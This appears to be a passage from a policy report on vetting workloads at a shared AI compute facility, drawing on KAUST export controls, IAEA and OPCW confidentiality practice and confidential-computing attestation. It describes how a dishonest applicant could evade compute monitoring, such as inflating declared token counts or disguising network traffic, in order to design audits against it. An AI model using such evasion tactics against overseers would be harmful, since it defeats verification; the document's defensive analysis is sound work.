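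A summary can be even shorter. KAUST also offers its own researchers a separate cloud cluster of 128 GPUs. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) asks for a project description and a justification of the computing, each at most 500 words. In return for this short application, users accept that KAUST will log and monitor everything they do on the cluster.

The broadest account of the controls that came with the GPU licence is *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. The firm is the GPU partition's paid security consultant, approved by the US Commerce Department, and discloses this interest in a footnote. *Verifying the Stack* argues for giving such consultants a permanent role in AI exports. It reports that KAUST adapted its existing review system, including a committee that dates from 2009, to cover data governance, screening of end uses and "AI model controls".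 It recommends authorising each large project of this kind separately and controlling the export of trained weights, but gives no details of how KAUST does either.

KAUST's recruitment notices support part of this account. According to one, reposted on a job site, an export compliance manager reviews research proposals and access requests, and checks users against government lists and the licence conditions. KAUST's *Export Compliance Coordinator* (2026) describes a colleague who keeps the clearance records and gathers evidence for audits.

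The consultants have a commercial reason to praise the arrangement, so their reservations deserve some weight. They write that checking end uses "remains only partially solved". Inspecting a job's inputs and outputs conflicts with the customer's confidentiality, and methods that avoid this conflict are still immature. They also list protecting trained weights among the unsolved problems.

Other research centres have written rules on both points. NAISS (2026), which runs Sweden's national academic supercomputers, makes users promise not to transfer AI models or weights to countries or organisations under sanctions or export restrictions. At GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, a project's label can decide whether a researcher from an embargoed country may join. GWDG's *Export Control* allows such a person to join a "civil" project with limited computing access. They can join a "dual-use"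 project only if its leader obtains official consent, and they cannot join a "military" one. These rules require applicants to reveal almost nothing, but they depend on people keeping promises and choosing labels honestly.

KAUST is good evidence that a large computing centre can run on written proposals and that researchers will put up with the forms. It is weaker evidence that the forms prevent misuse, because the GPU partition has been running for less than a year and KAUST does not seem to have published figures on refusals or false declarations. Many of its users are also its own staff and students, whom it can discipline, whereas an international body would have much less power over a foreign company.

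### Companies that pay to keep their results private

US national laboratories have a separate arrangement for companies that do not want to publish. Under the Department of Energy's *Access to High Technology User Facilities at DOE National Laboratories*, a company can sign a proprietary user agreement and pay the full cost of using the equipment. With limited exceptions, it then keeps the technical data and the rights to any inventions.

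Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *User Agreements* requires these users to pay in advance. Users who intend to publish may bring proprietary data or software if everything they produce is non-proprietary. The biotechnology firm couldn't use this route, because the weights it wants to keep proprietary are what it would produce.

The public learns very little about proprietary work. The *Proprietary User Agreement* of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California allows the title and scope of the work to be made public, but the standard agreement describes the scope only as "Proprietary use of the computational resources at NERSC". Under NERSC's *ALCC Proprietary User Agreement*, industrial users who win time through a Department of Energy programme pay only part of the full price or nothing.

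Users who pay for confidentiality may still have to let the laboratory review their proposed work. The Molecular Foundry at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a nanoscience centre rather than a computing centre, lets proprietary users keep their results private but still requires them to have an approved, peer-reviewed proposal, according to its *User Agreements* page. The laboratories are therefore a precedent for charging applicants who want to keep their results private, but not for approving a workload that nobody has examined.

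Charging the full cost would also make summary review a little more reliable. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the biotechnology firm's ten days would cost about $370,000, while one pass over the data would cost about $17,500. A firm that pays 21 times what it needs to probably has a reason, and the reviewer can ask for it. People routinely ask for a generous margin where time is free. KAUST's *Apply for Access* says this is the case for the university's own researchers on the ordinary processors. However, a rich company or a government would hardly notice the extra cost.

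### What the operator sees without opening a file

An operator learns a good deal about a job just by running it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules. It concludes that the billing records and basic technical data these companies already have would probably be enough to distinguish large-scale training from other work and to measure how much computing a job has used.

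For the protein model, the bill would show how many GPUs the firm used and for how long. The facility could use an electricity meter to tell whether the chips were busy. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at full load 512 of them would use about 4 megawatt-hours in the half-day that the declared training needs, and about 86 in ten days.

The usual figure for GPU utilisation is the share of time when a chip was running any program, so a chip can show 100% while doing very little arithmetic. Operators can get a better estimate from more detailed counters on the chip.

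Network traffic gives a rough idea of what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, the chips exchange updates at every step. Each of the declared job's 5,000 steps would take about eight seconds, so the traffic would probably rise and fall about every eight seconds. If that interval changed on the second day, the reviewer could ask whether the firm had started training a different model. A model answering questions from outside users would send and receive data over the facility's external connection, which a training run has little need to do.

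The reviewer can compare these records with the declaration during the run, and the applicant discloses little. A rival who obtained the records would learn when the firm trains, at what scale and whether a run ended early, but would not get any data or weights. But the reviewer has to trust whoever keeps the records. If a national company from the host state runs the machines, the reviewer might want its own meter on the power supply.

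None of these measurements would show what data the firm is training the model on. A model trained on toxins uses as much electricity as one trained on enzymes. Heim and colleagues write that nobody could yet check the type of training data without access to the customer's code and data. They also list resistance to evasion as an open problem. A dishonest customer could slow a job down, add pointless calculations or break up the traffic pattern to make one kind of work look like another.

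A careful cheat might not need any of these tricks. The firm could declare 420 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, so that the declared training would fill the whole ten days. That is about two billion proteins, which would not look absurd because public collections already hold billions of sequences. The bill, the electricity and the traffic would all match the declaration. Or the firm could give every number truthfully and lie only about which proteins it uses. Even if cryptographic methods one day let an applicant prove a declared figure without showing the files, a proof of the token count would not expose that lie.

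### Auditing one job in ten

To catch a false but consistent declaration, someone has to look inside at least some of the jobs. The facility could accept most of them on a summary and choose a few at random for an audit, which might be a full-code review with access to the data, or a rerun of part of the job. If each job has a 10% chance of an audit, a cheat who needs ten jobs escapes every time with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of catching the cheat at least once is therefore:

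1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

This assumes that the draws are independent, that the applicant cannot predict them, that cheating requires all ten jobs, and that an audit always exposes a dishonest job. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a deceptive applicant can hide a lot from people who read its code. If audits expose only half of the dishonest jobs they examine, the chance of detection falls to 40%. If the applicant can do all the work in one large job, the chance is only 10%, even if audits never fail.

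The facility can remove the advantage of combining jobs by making large ones more likely to face an audit. If a standard job has a 10% chance of an audit, a job n times as large should have a chance of 1 − 0.9^n. A job ten times the standard size then has a 65% chance of an audit, the same as the chance that at least one of ten standard jobs is audited. To raise that chance to 95%, the facility would have to audit about 26% of standard jobs.

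If the audit comes after the firm has taken its weights home, the reviewer may detect the cheating but cannot get the model back. The facility could make the audit draw before releasing the weights and keep them until any audit is over, though this leaves a copy in the building for longer.

The auditors also need to see the real files, not a clean set the applicant has prepared. To prevent a swap, applicants could submit a digital fingerprint of each file with the declaration. This is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A match shows that the auditors have the files the applicant registered, but not that the machines ran them.

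Whether a 65% risk deters anyone depends on the penalty. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a company could keep very few AI chips of its own, so losing access to the shared facility could end most of its large-scale work. Few companies would take that risk. A government that wanted one particular model might, especially if it could apply through a firm it was willing to lose.

Auditing a sample of jobs takes far fewer reviewers than fully reviewing every job. Suppose the facility receives 1,000 jobs a year and each full review takes 250 hours, the earlier estimate for a large body of unfamiliar code. Reviewing every job would take about 150 full-time reviewers, and reviewing a 10% sample would take about 15.

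An audit exposes the code and data that the summary kept private, and honest firms are as likely to be audited as cheats. A firm that runs ten jobs has a 65% chance of having to show them at least once. The harm depends on whether the firm's secrets change from job to job. One audit might reveal only one of several datasets, but the biotechnology firm's routine for turning proteins into tokens would be in every job, and a reader needs to see it only once. For a regular customer whose main secret is a routine like that, random audits would probably delay exposure more than prevent it.

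## How do international inspectorates keep what they learn?

A regular customer of the facility would eventually have to show its secrets to an auditor, and would want to know what the auditor does with them afterwards. Two international bodies have decades of experience handling secrets learned during inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. Both send foreign inspectors into working plants whose owners may have competitors in the inspectors' home countries.

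### A duty to ask for little

The Agency calls its inspections and the accounting behind them "safeguards", and each state accepts them in an agreement. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the main texts. The oldest, INFCIRC/66, dates from the 1960s and now matters for only a few states. It requires the Agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Inspectors may share such secrets only with the Director General, who heads the Agency, and with colleagues whom the Director General has authorised because they need them for safeguards work.

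INFCIRC/153, from 1972, is the model for the International Atomic Energy Agency's agreements with the many states that have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. It repeats the duty of confidentiality and forbids the Agency to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The main exception is that the Agency may share information with its own staff and governing board, but only as far as its work requires.

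The same text also limits what the Agency may collect to the minimum it needs to do its job. This limit is workable because the Agency mainly needs to know two things, how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds and whether any is missing. Its technical conclusion is a figure for the missing amount, with a margin of error. Inspectors measure at agreed "strategic points" and often don't need to examine the process between them.

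In a plant that enriches uranium, for example, the valuable secret is the design of the centrifuges. Inspectors can weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium that go in and come out without knowing how the machines work. But they occasionally need to look inside the centrifuge hall, because the operator could rearrange the pipes to make weapons-grade material. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology and the Agency worked out a compromise that allows short visits to the hall at about two hours' notice.

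A reviewer at a compute facility could follow the same rule if the only question were how much computing a job uses, since the operator can measure that from outside. But the reviewer of the biotechnology firm's protein model also has to determine whether the proteins are dangerous, and the minimum information needed for that includes the firm's most valuable data.

### Papers that stay at home

If a state considers certain design information particularly sensitive, INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to be prepared to examine it on the state's own premises at the state's request. The state does not have to send a copy to Vienna, but it must keep the documents ready in case inspectors want to see them again.

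An American company claims this protection through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants and normally forwards their information to the IAEA. Section 75.13 of the NRC's regulations, *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, sets out the procedure. The company must make its request when it submits the information, identify the document or passage it wants protected, and give its full reasons. The material must be something the company customarily keeps confidential.

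The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the inspectors. It also considers the IAEA's duty of secrecy, which presumably makes some requests harder to justify. If the NRC grants the request, it chooses a place where inspectors can still readily see the document. A company that wants a document withheld from both the American public and the IAEA has to ask for both, because a request for the first does not cover the second.

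The biotechnology firm could use a similar procedure to protect its routine for turning proteins into tokens. It would mark that file as particularly sensitive when it applied, and a reviewer would read it at the firm's offices, so the review office would have no copy in its email or shared folders. The firm would still have to trust whoever rules on such requests. In the American system that is a national regulator, which sees the document itself, so the procedure would not help a firm that fears its own government.

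Unlike a reactor, which stays in place after inspectors leave, a workload has to be sent to the facility to run. Examining the file at the firm's offices therefore protects it from the reviewer's colleagues but not from the facility's operator. The reviewer would also need a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm later that the firm had submitted the same version it showed.

### Covering part of the machine

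After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places. They can ask to see any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the site.

Article 7 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol allows managed access, in which the inspected party may shield sensitive items but must still answer the inspector's question. A state can request it to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons. It can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to request this. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what is needed to give credible assurance that the location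 contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

A dispute over Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende shows how the bargaining can go. In 2004, Brazil refused to let inspectors see the plant's centrifuges, which it had covered with panels, because it said the design was its own and commercially valuable. Critics suspected that it wanted to hide where the design came from. After months of talks, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around them, so they could check where the uranium was going, which was their main concern. Brazil has never accepted the Additional Protocol, so the parties settled the dispute under an older agreement.

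A similar form of managed access might work for part of the protein data. The firm could show the sequences but hide the laboratory measurements attached to them, since a specialist can judge most of the danger from the sequences alone. A rival would find the sequences less useful without the measurements. Managed access seems much harder to apply to the finished weights, which a reviewer cannot interpret even with nothing hidden.

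INFCIRC/66 also bars inspectors from operating a plant themselves or directing its staff to carry out a particular operation. A compute facility could copy this rule almost unchanged. The reviewer would ask to see a file, and the applicant's engineer would open it. A reviewer who never touches the keyboard has fewer chances to copy anything, but has to trust that the engineer has opened the right file.

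### Choosing the inspector

States can also reject individual inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there, and if the state objects, the Agency has to propose someone else. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that does not reject an inspector within three months counts as having accepted them, though it can withdraw its acceptance later.

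Iran has often used its right to reject inspectors. In 2010 it barred two, accusing them of filing a false report and disclosing information too early. The Agency replied that the report was accurate and that it had full confidence in both inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several more, about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, condemned the decision but could not reverse it. Under INFCIRC/153, the Director General can refer repeated refusals that impede inspections to the Board, but this remedy is slow and political.

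An applicant could use the veto to keep out a reviewer who used to work for a rival. But if applicants objected to everyone who had worked at a leading AI company, a facility could run short of competent reviewers. Three months is also far too long for a ten-day job. A facility could publish a list of its reviewers once a year and let each regular applicant reject a fixed number, say two or three, before it submits any work.

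### Safes, separate networks and signed promises

Most of what outsiders know about how the IAEA handles information internally comes from the IAEA itself. The fullest description is in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Staff in the Department of Safeguards keep classified papers in safes inside secure offices, and their computer network is separate from the rest of the IAEA's. The department encrypts laptops and memory sticks and logs all activity on its systems for auditors to examine. It gives staff access only to the information they need for their safeguards duties.

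The Agency also has to let staff share information, since an inspector who sees only one document may miss that another contradicts it. A separate group of specialists therefore evaluates all the information about each state. A facility could similarly give each applicant a small fixed team, so that fewer people see the applicant's code but the team sees every version of it.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a system that gives more sensitive information stronger protection. The safeguards department keeps information at the higher classification levels on computers with no internet connection. It has also introduced a chatbot that uses an offline language model run on its own premises, so staff can use AI without sending inspection data to an outside company.

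Outside laboratories need to see some of the material too. The Agency's network of 26 qualified laboratories, in 13 countries and the European Commission, helps it analyse samples of nuclear material and dust. The Agency labels samples with code numbers so that a laboratory does not know which plant they came from. Code numbers would be less effective for the protein data, because a specialist would still have the sequences and might well guess whose they were.

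All employees sign a confidentiality undertaking before they see any Agency information and again when they leave, and the duty continues after they have gone. But unlike the bans in American patent cases, the undertaking does not stop a former inspector from working for a company in the same industry. This may not matter much in the nuclear industry, but it would in AI.

### What 35 governments receive

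The Agency answers to a 35-state Board of Governors, so anything the Board receives reaches 35 governments. The agreements allow the Agency to give the Board specific information about a state, but only as far as the Agency's duties require. Each year the Board receives a full report on safeguards and decides whether to publish a statement of the conclusions and a summary. It also receives restricted reports on difficult cases such as Iran.

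Journalists regularly obtain these reports. On 4 June 2026, the news agency AFP saw a confidential report in which the Agency called its lack of access to Iranian nuclear sites a "proliferation concern", according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. The Agency's 2014 description of its security measures is marked "Restricted Distribution", but the blog Arms Control Law had posted a copy by September of that year.

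Some leaks don't come from the Agency's own material. In November 2012, the Associated Press published a graph that was supposed to show Iranian calculations for a nuclear explosion. Officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had supplied it, and physicists soon pointed out errors in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that the Agency had relied increasingly on information from outside parties since the early 1990s, some of it not public. It warned that careless handling of such data would seriously damage the Agency's credibility.

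It is not surprising that restricted reports get out. If each of 35 delegations had just a 5% chance of leaking a particular report, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.95^35 ≈ 83%

The 5% is only an assumption, but the result suggests that an AI facility should tell its governing board as little as possible about any one workload. The board could receive the number of applications, the decisions and the reasons in general terms. A dispute over a refusal would be harder to handle this way, because the governments deciding it would want details.

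Journalists have obtained mostly political material, such as figures on enriched uranium and complaints about access. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company's industrial secrets leaking from the Agency. This is mildly reassuring, but a company that lost a design this way might never find out, or might prefer not to say so.

### An old server

At least one theft of data from the Agency is well documented. In November 2012, a group using the Iranian name Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the Agency. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reports that the details came from an old server, which the Agency said it had shut down some time before. The hackers called on the scientists to press for an investigation of Israel's nuclear programme.

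An IAEA spokesperson told the Associated Press (2012) that experts had been working to remove any "possible vulnerability" in the server even before it was hacked. According to Arms Control Wonk's blog post *IAEA Hacking* (2012), nobody had wiped the machine. The hackers later published more data, which they said proved they could reach highly sensitive information. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, was confident that they had not stolen sensitive information about inspections (The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*).

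The hackers took names and contact details, but their larger claim is unproven. A hostile group could still use the contact details to threaten or deceive the people listed. A facility would have the same problem with retired equipment on a much larger scale. It would have to erase every saved copy of an applicant's model before moving the old disks.

### Iran's accusations

Iran makes a much more serious charge, that the Agency has passed inspection information to countries that then attacked Iran. In June 2025, Iranian officials and news agencies accused the Agency of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists. That month, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several scientists, and the United States also carried out strikes. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

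In early November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi personally. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become part of the enemy and was passing information to it, according to *İran*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported the same accusation.

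The attacks happened, and restricted reports steadily reach the press. No evidence that outsiders could check seems to support the allegation that inspectors or Grossi secretly passed on information. The bombing of sites that the inspectors knew about is not evidence of a leak, because the main sites had been public knowledge for years, and Israel and the United States have their own satellites and spies.

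Grossi replied in 2025 that the decision to attack was political and that the IAEA's reports had not caused it. This doesn't answer the charge of leaking as well as it answers Iran's complaint that the reports served as a pretext. The IAEA says that only staff who need safeguards information for their work can see it. It also points out that its statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency. Outsiders can't verify either point, so a state that distrusts the IAEA has little reason to change its mind.

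Another inspectorate did face well-supported reports of spying. In the 1990s, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons, using many experts on loan from their governments. American newspapers reported in 1999, citing US officials, that American intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The case is a good reason not to staff a review office with people whose home governments still pay them. It does not support Iran's charge against the Agency, which employs its own inspectors.

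### The chemical inspectors' system

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which created the OPCW, has a Confidentiality Annex that, like the nuclear agreements, limits the inspectorate to requiring the minimum information. The annex also goes further than those agreements. Inspectors can leave photographs and plans locked up at the plant if they need them only for inspecting that plant. The OPCW must, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it concerns. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee is cleared to see confidential information about that state.

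OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) says the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, who may stay for no more than seven years. If departures were spread evenly, about 14 would leave each year, and about 70 former inspectors would be under a secrecy agreement at any time. Five years might be enough for most AI training methods, which go out of date quickly, but the biotechnology firm's laboratory data could be valuable for longer.

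If someone breaches confidentiality, the Director-General must investigate, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. It has 20 members, drawn from all regions of the world, and does not seem to have had a case to settle. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a chemical company that lost a formula through an inspector might see the inspector punished but could not claim compensation from the organisation.

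The OPCW's investigators concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over the inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Both disputed the criticism of their conduct. The leaked documents concerned a disagreement within the inquiry, not any company's secrets. The organisation is also a target for spies. Its host state, the Netherlands, protected its files in April 2018 by catching and expelling four Russian military intelligence officers who were near its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Russia denied any wrongdoing.

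The OPCW's most useful idea for a compute facility is probably an instrument that limits what inspectors can see. Inspectors can bring a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and breaks each one into a pattern of fragments that identifies it. In normal mode, inspectors would see nearly everything in the sample, including ingredients the company wants to keep secret. In restricted mode, the software compares the patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention and shows only the matches.

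The company then has to trust the software, and the inspectors accept that they will not see a dangerous chemical that isn't in the library. The Convention's lists did not include nerve agents of the type used in the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, until 2020, so until then an instrument that reported only listed chemicals would have missed them. A program that checked the biotechnology firm's proteins against a list of known toxins could likewise report only the matches, but it would miss any toxin that wasn't on the list. Physicists have designed similar devices that confirm an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

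The Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one state can demand a search of almost any site in another. Under managed access, the inspected state can cover equipment, remove papers from offices, limit sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals, log off its computers and turn off data displays. Inspectors at a chemical plant can usually do without the computers, but a reviewer at a compute facility is there to check them. States have been reluctant to use challenge inspections, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that formal challenges have gone unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

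### Stolen weights work immediately

The inspectorates' record is fairly good, but they mostly hold information that is expensive to use. The best-known theft of nuclear technology was by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who was not an inspector but an employee of a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan's project had government funding and bought parts from suppliers across Europe, but it still took until the early 1980s or so to make weapons-grade uranium, which gave other countries years to notice the purchases and object.

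The Agency's files mostly describe plants and materials that are kept elsewhere, whereas a compute facility would hold the valuable asset itself, such as the biotechnology firm's finished model. Someone who copied that model could use it the same day with a few GPUs and no factory. The copying would also leave no gap in the accounts, unlike the removal of material from a nuclear plant.

A confidentiality undertaking can deter people with careers and pensions to lose, and punishment afterwards may still limit the damage if the stolen design takes ten years to build. The undertaking does much less for an applicant whose weights are already on a rival's machines. It is better suited to protecting the declaration, the reviewers' notes and general knowledge of the firm's plans, which a competitor would need time to turn into a product.

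Staff discipline would also be harder to maintain at a compute facility, because reviewers would have a strong financial reason to leave for the companies whose code they had read. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW's limit on tenure already causes a loss of expertise, and a facility that copied it would regularly push experienced reviewers into the industry.

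Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless want an AI inspectorate to be modeled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. They also warn that it would have to revise its procedures continually, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, while the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 largely still hold. The confidentiality rules would need revising too, since a training method that should be kept in a locked room this year may be published by next year, and reviewers may receive new kinds of files that no rule covers yet.

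An applicant could reasonably accept a version of the Vienna rules for the review office, under which sensitive files are examined at the applicant's own premises and the applicant can refuse certain reviewers. The review would then go ahead with some items hidden from view and some of the best reviewers excluded. These rules would not stop an administrator in the machine hall who has every clearance and has signed an undertaking from copying the weights while the job runs.

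## How can confidential computing check a workload without exposing it?

Confidential computing runs a workload in a protected part of the machine, the trusted execution environment, and hides it from everyone outside. This would keep administrators from copying the weights during a run. The chip can also sign a statement of which software is running in that environment. With both features, a facility could have a program inspect the workload without the applicant showing it to anyone.

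### From a secret in the chip to a released key

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, as Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). The chip uses these numbers to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the server starts, a process called secure boot makes each piece of software check the maker's signature on the next piece before running it, and stop if the signature is wrong. This keeps out software from unknown sources, but an approved maker may have signed hundreds of versions, some with known flaws. The machine therefore also measures what it loads by calculating a hash of each piece. A hash is a digital fingerprint that auditors could also use to catch swapped files. The common SHA-256 method turns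 a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The chip also creates a new key to encrypt the protected environment's memory, and destroys the key when the environment shuts down. No software, including the operator's, can read this key, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees only encrypted data. On a server with GPUs, the protection extends to the GPU's memory and to the link between the GPU and the main processor.

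Attestation lets someone confirm all this remotely. The biotechnology firm's computer would send the server a random number. The chip would return a signed report containing that number, the hashes of the loaded software and a public key that the environment created when it started. The random number shows that the report is new, not a copy of an earlier, genuine one. If the hashes matched those the firm expected, its computer would use the public key to encrypt the decryption key for its files and send the encrypted key to the server, a step called key release. The facility would hold only encrypted files until then, and only that environment could open them afterwards.

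A matching hash is useful only if the firm knows which source code the software was built from. The reviewers in Banbury mostly could not establish this for Huawei's products. Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds, in which anyone who builds the software from the public source gets the same file and therefore the same hash. One honest person who repeats the build and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

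Nobody outside Intel or AMD can do this for the lowest layers of software in their processors, because the source code is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the layer is the same for every user, so an operator cannot tailor it to one victim. They say the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break the protection. A Chinese applicant might find that plausible, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Researchers have also broken some of these protections without a manufacturer's help.

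### Hidden from the operator, or tested unseen

Cloud companies sell confidential computing mainly to protect a customer from the cloud company itself. If the biotechnology firm used the facility this way, it would both load its own software into the sealed GPUs and check the attestation report. The operator could not steal the protein data, but the reviewer would receive at most the hash of a program it had never read.

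The reviewer needs a program that both sides have accepted to test a workload it cannot see. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each confirms by attestation that the machine is running that program before sending a balance. The program limits what each learns about the other, while the hardware guarantees only that the machine is running that program.

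The two uses are easy to confuse because they rely on the same chips and reports. A facility that bought the hardware without agreeing on such a program would protect its applicants well, but its reviewer would be unable to check their workloads.

### The protein model goes through the checker

At a facility, the agreed program would be a checker that examines a workload and outputs only a verdict. The closest published design is *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which runs safety tests on a finished model while hiding the model from the tester and the tests from the model's owner. The design could be adapted to screen the protein job as follows.

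1. The reviewer writes a checker that compares the starting weights with the public model, reads the number of training steps in the settings file and compares every protein with a list of known toxins. The firm reads the source to make sure that nothing except the verdict can get out. Both sides build the program and get the same hash.
2. The firm encrypts its code, data and settings with its own key and uploads them.
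3. The operator starts the checker in a trusted execution environment. The server sends attestation reports to the firm and the reviewer, and each confirms that it has loaded the agreed checker and nothing else.
4. The firm's system releases the decryption key to that environment.
5. The checker opens the files, examines them and signs a record containing the verdict, its own hash and the workload's hash. The environment then erases everything and shuts down.
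6. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, accepts only a job with that hash and a favourable verdict.

If the checker can return only "permitted" or one of seven reasons for refusal, it has eight possible outputs. Even a malicious checker's verdict could therefore leak at most three bits of information about the firm's data, which total more than 300 billion bits.

The last step is hard because the scheduler sees only encrypted files and cannot calculate the hash of their contents. A small loader program inside each protected server would have to calculate it after decryption and refuse to start the workload if the hash did not match. Schnabl and colleagues' system does a similar check before it lets users query a model, confirming that the model has the same hash as the one that passed the audit. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify international agreements recommends the same kind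 of check, since a state might otherwise submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses.

The signed record would also help an applicant who wants to appeal. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a similar record for funding agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. It links the hash of the original application to the exact version of the assessing program and to the result, so an appeal board can confirm that nobody altered any of them. A firm refused by the facility could likewise show which version of the checker was used and which files it examined.

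A hash can reveal a little information. If the firm used a public dataset, a rival could hash known public datasets and look for a match. The firm can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the files before hashing them.

The finished weights do not exist when the checker runs, so the workload's hash can't cover them. The training environment could sign a hash of the weights at the end of the run, and a second checker could then test what the model can do before the firm takes it out of the facility.

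### Two trials between organisations

In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic ran the first trial of this kind between two organisations, evaluating a model together on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud with software from the nonprofit OpenMined. The trial involved no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's confidential tests. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of the model and data. Both organisations then read and signed the code before the actual model and data files went into the protected environment.

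The trial described in OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the parties spent nearly all the rest agreeing what to run. Both parties were cooperative and had nothing at stake, and the code was simple. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which an AI company would normally want to hide. According to OpenMined, the trial missed its central goal because neither side had put in confidential material.

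A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Singapore's AI safety institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) had tested a version of Gemini Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, with unpublished prompts. AVERI drew its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The setup hid the model's weights from these outside evaluators and their prompts from Google.

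But the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own service verified the attestation reports. Outsiders cannot rebuild the protected machine's operating system exactly, because each build includes private signing keys. Trask and colleagues had also worked out how Google could hide parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions that cannot send data out. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition was too much work, so some of the code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. A reviewer at a facility would also have to decide whether to accept uninspected code, but from applicants who may be trying to deceive the facility.

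The test used a single H100. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing does. In a related project, EleutherAI, an AI research group, used OpenMined's software to show that outsiders can run tests on a private training dataset without seeing it. Because that project dealt with data, it is closer to what a reviewer would ask about the proteins.

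### Sealed services on the market

Large companies already offer confidential inference, in which a trained model answers questions inside a trusted execution environment. According to Bicakci, Microsoft Azure publishes a policy listing which versions of the model, software and standing instructions its service may load. Anthropic has described tools that would protect its own weights from theft and show users that their data stay private. NVIDIA markets a version for companies that want to run their most advanced models in other people's data centres (NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*).

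NCC Group (2025), an outside security consultancy, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute service. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the work. The review did not cover the confidential computing platform based on AMD's processors, so it provides little evidence about the hardware that much of the protection depends on.

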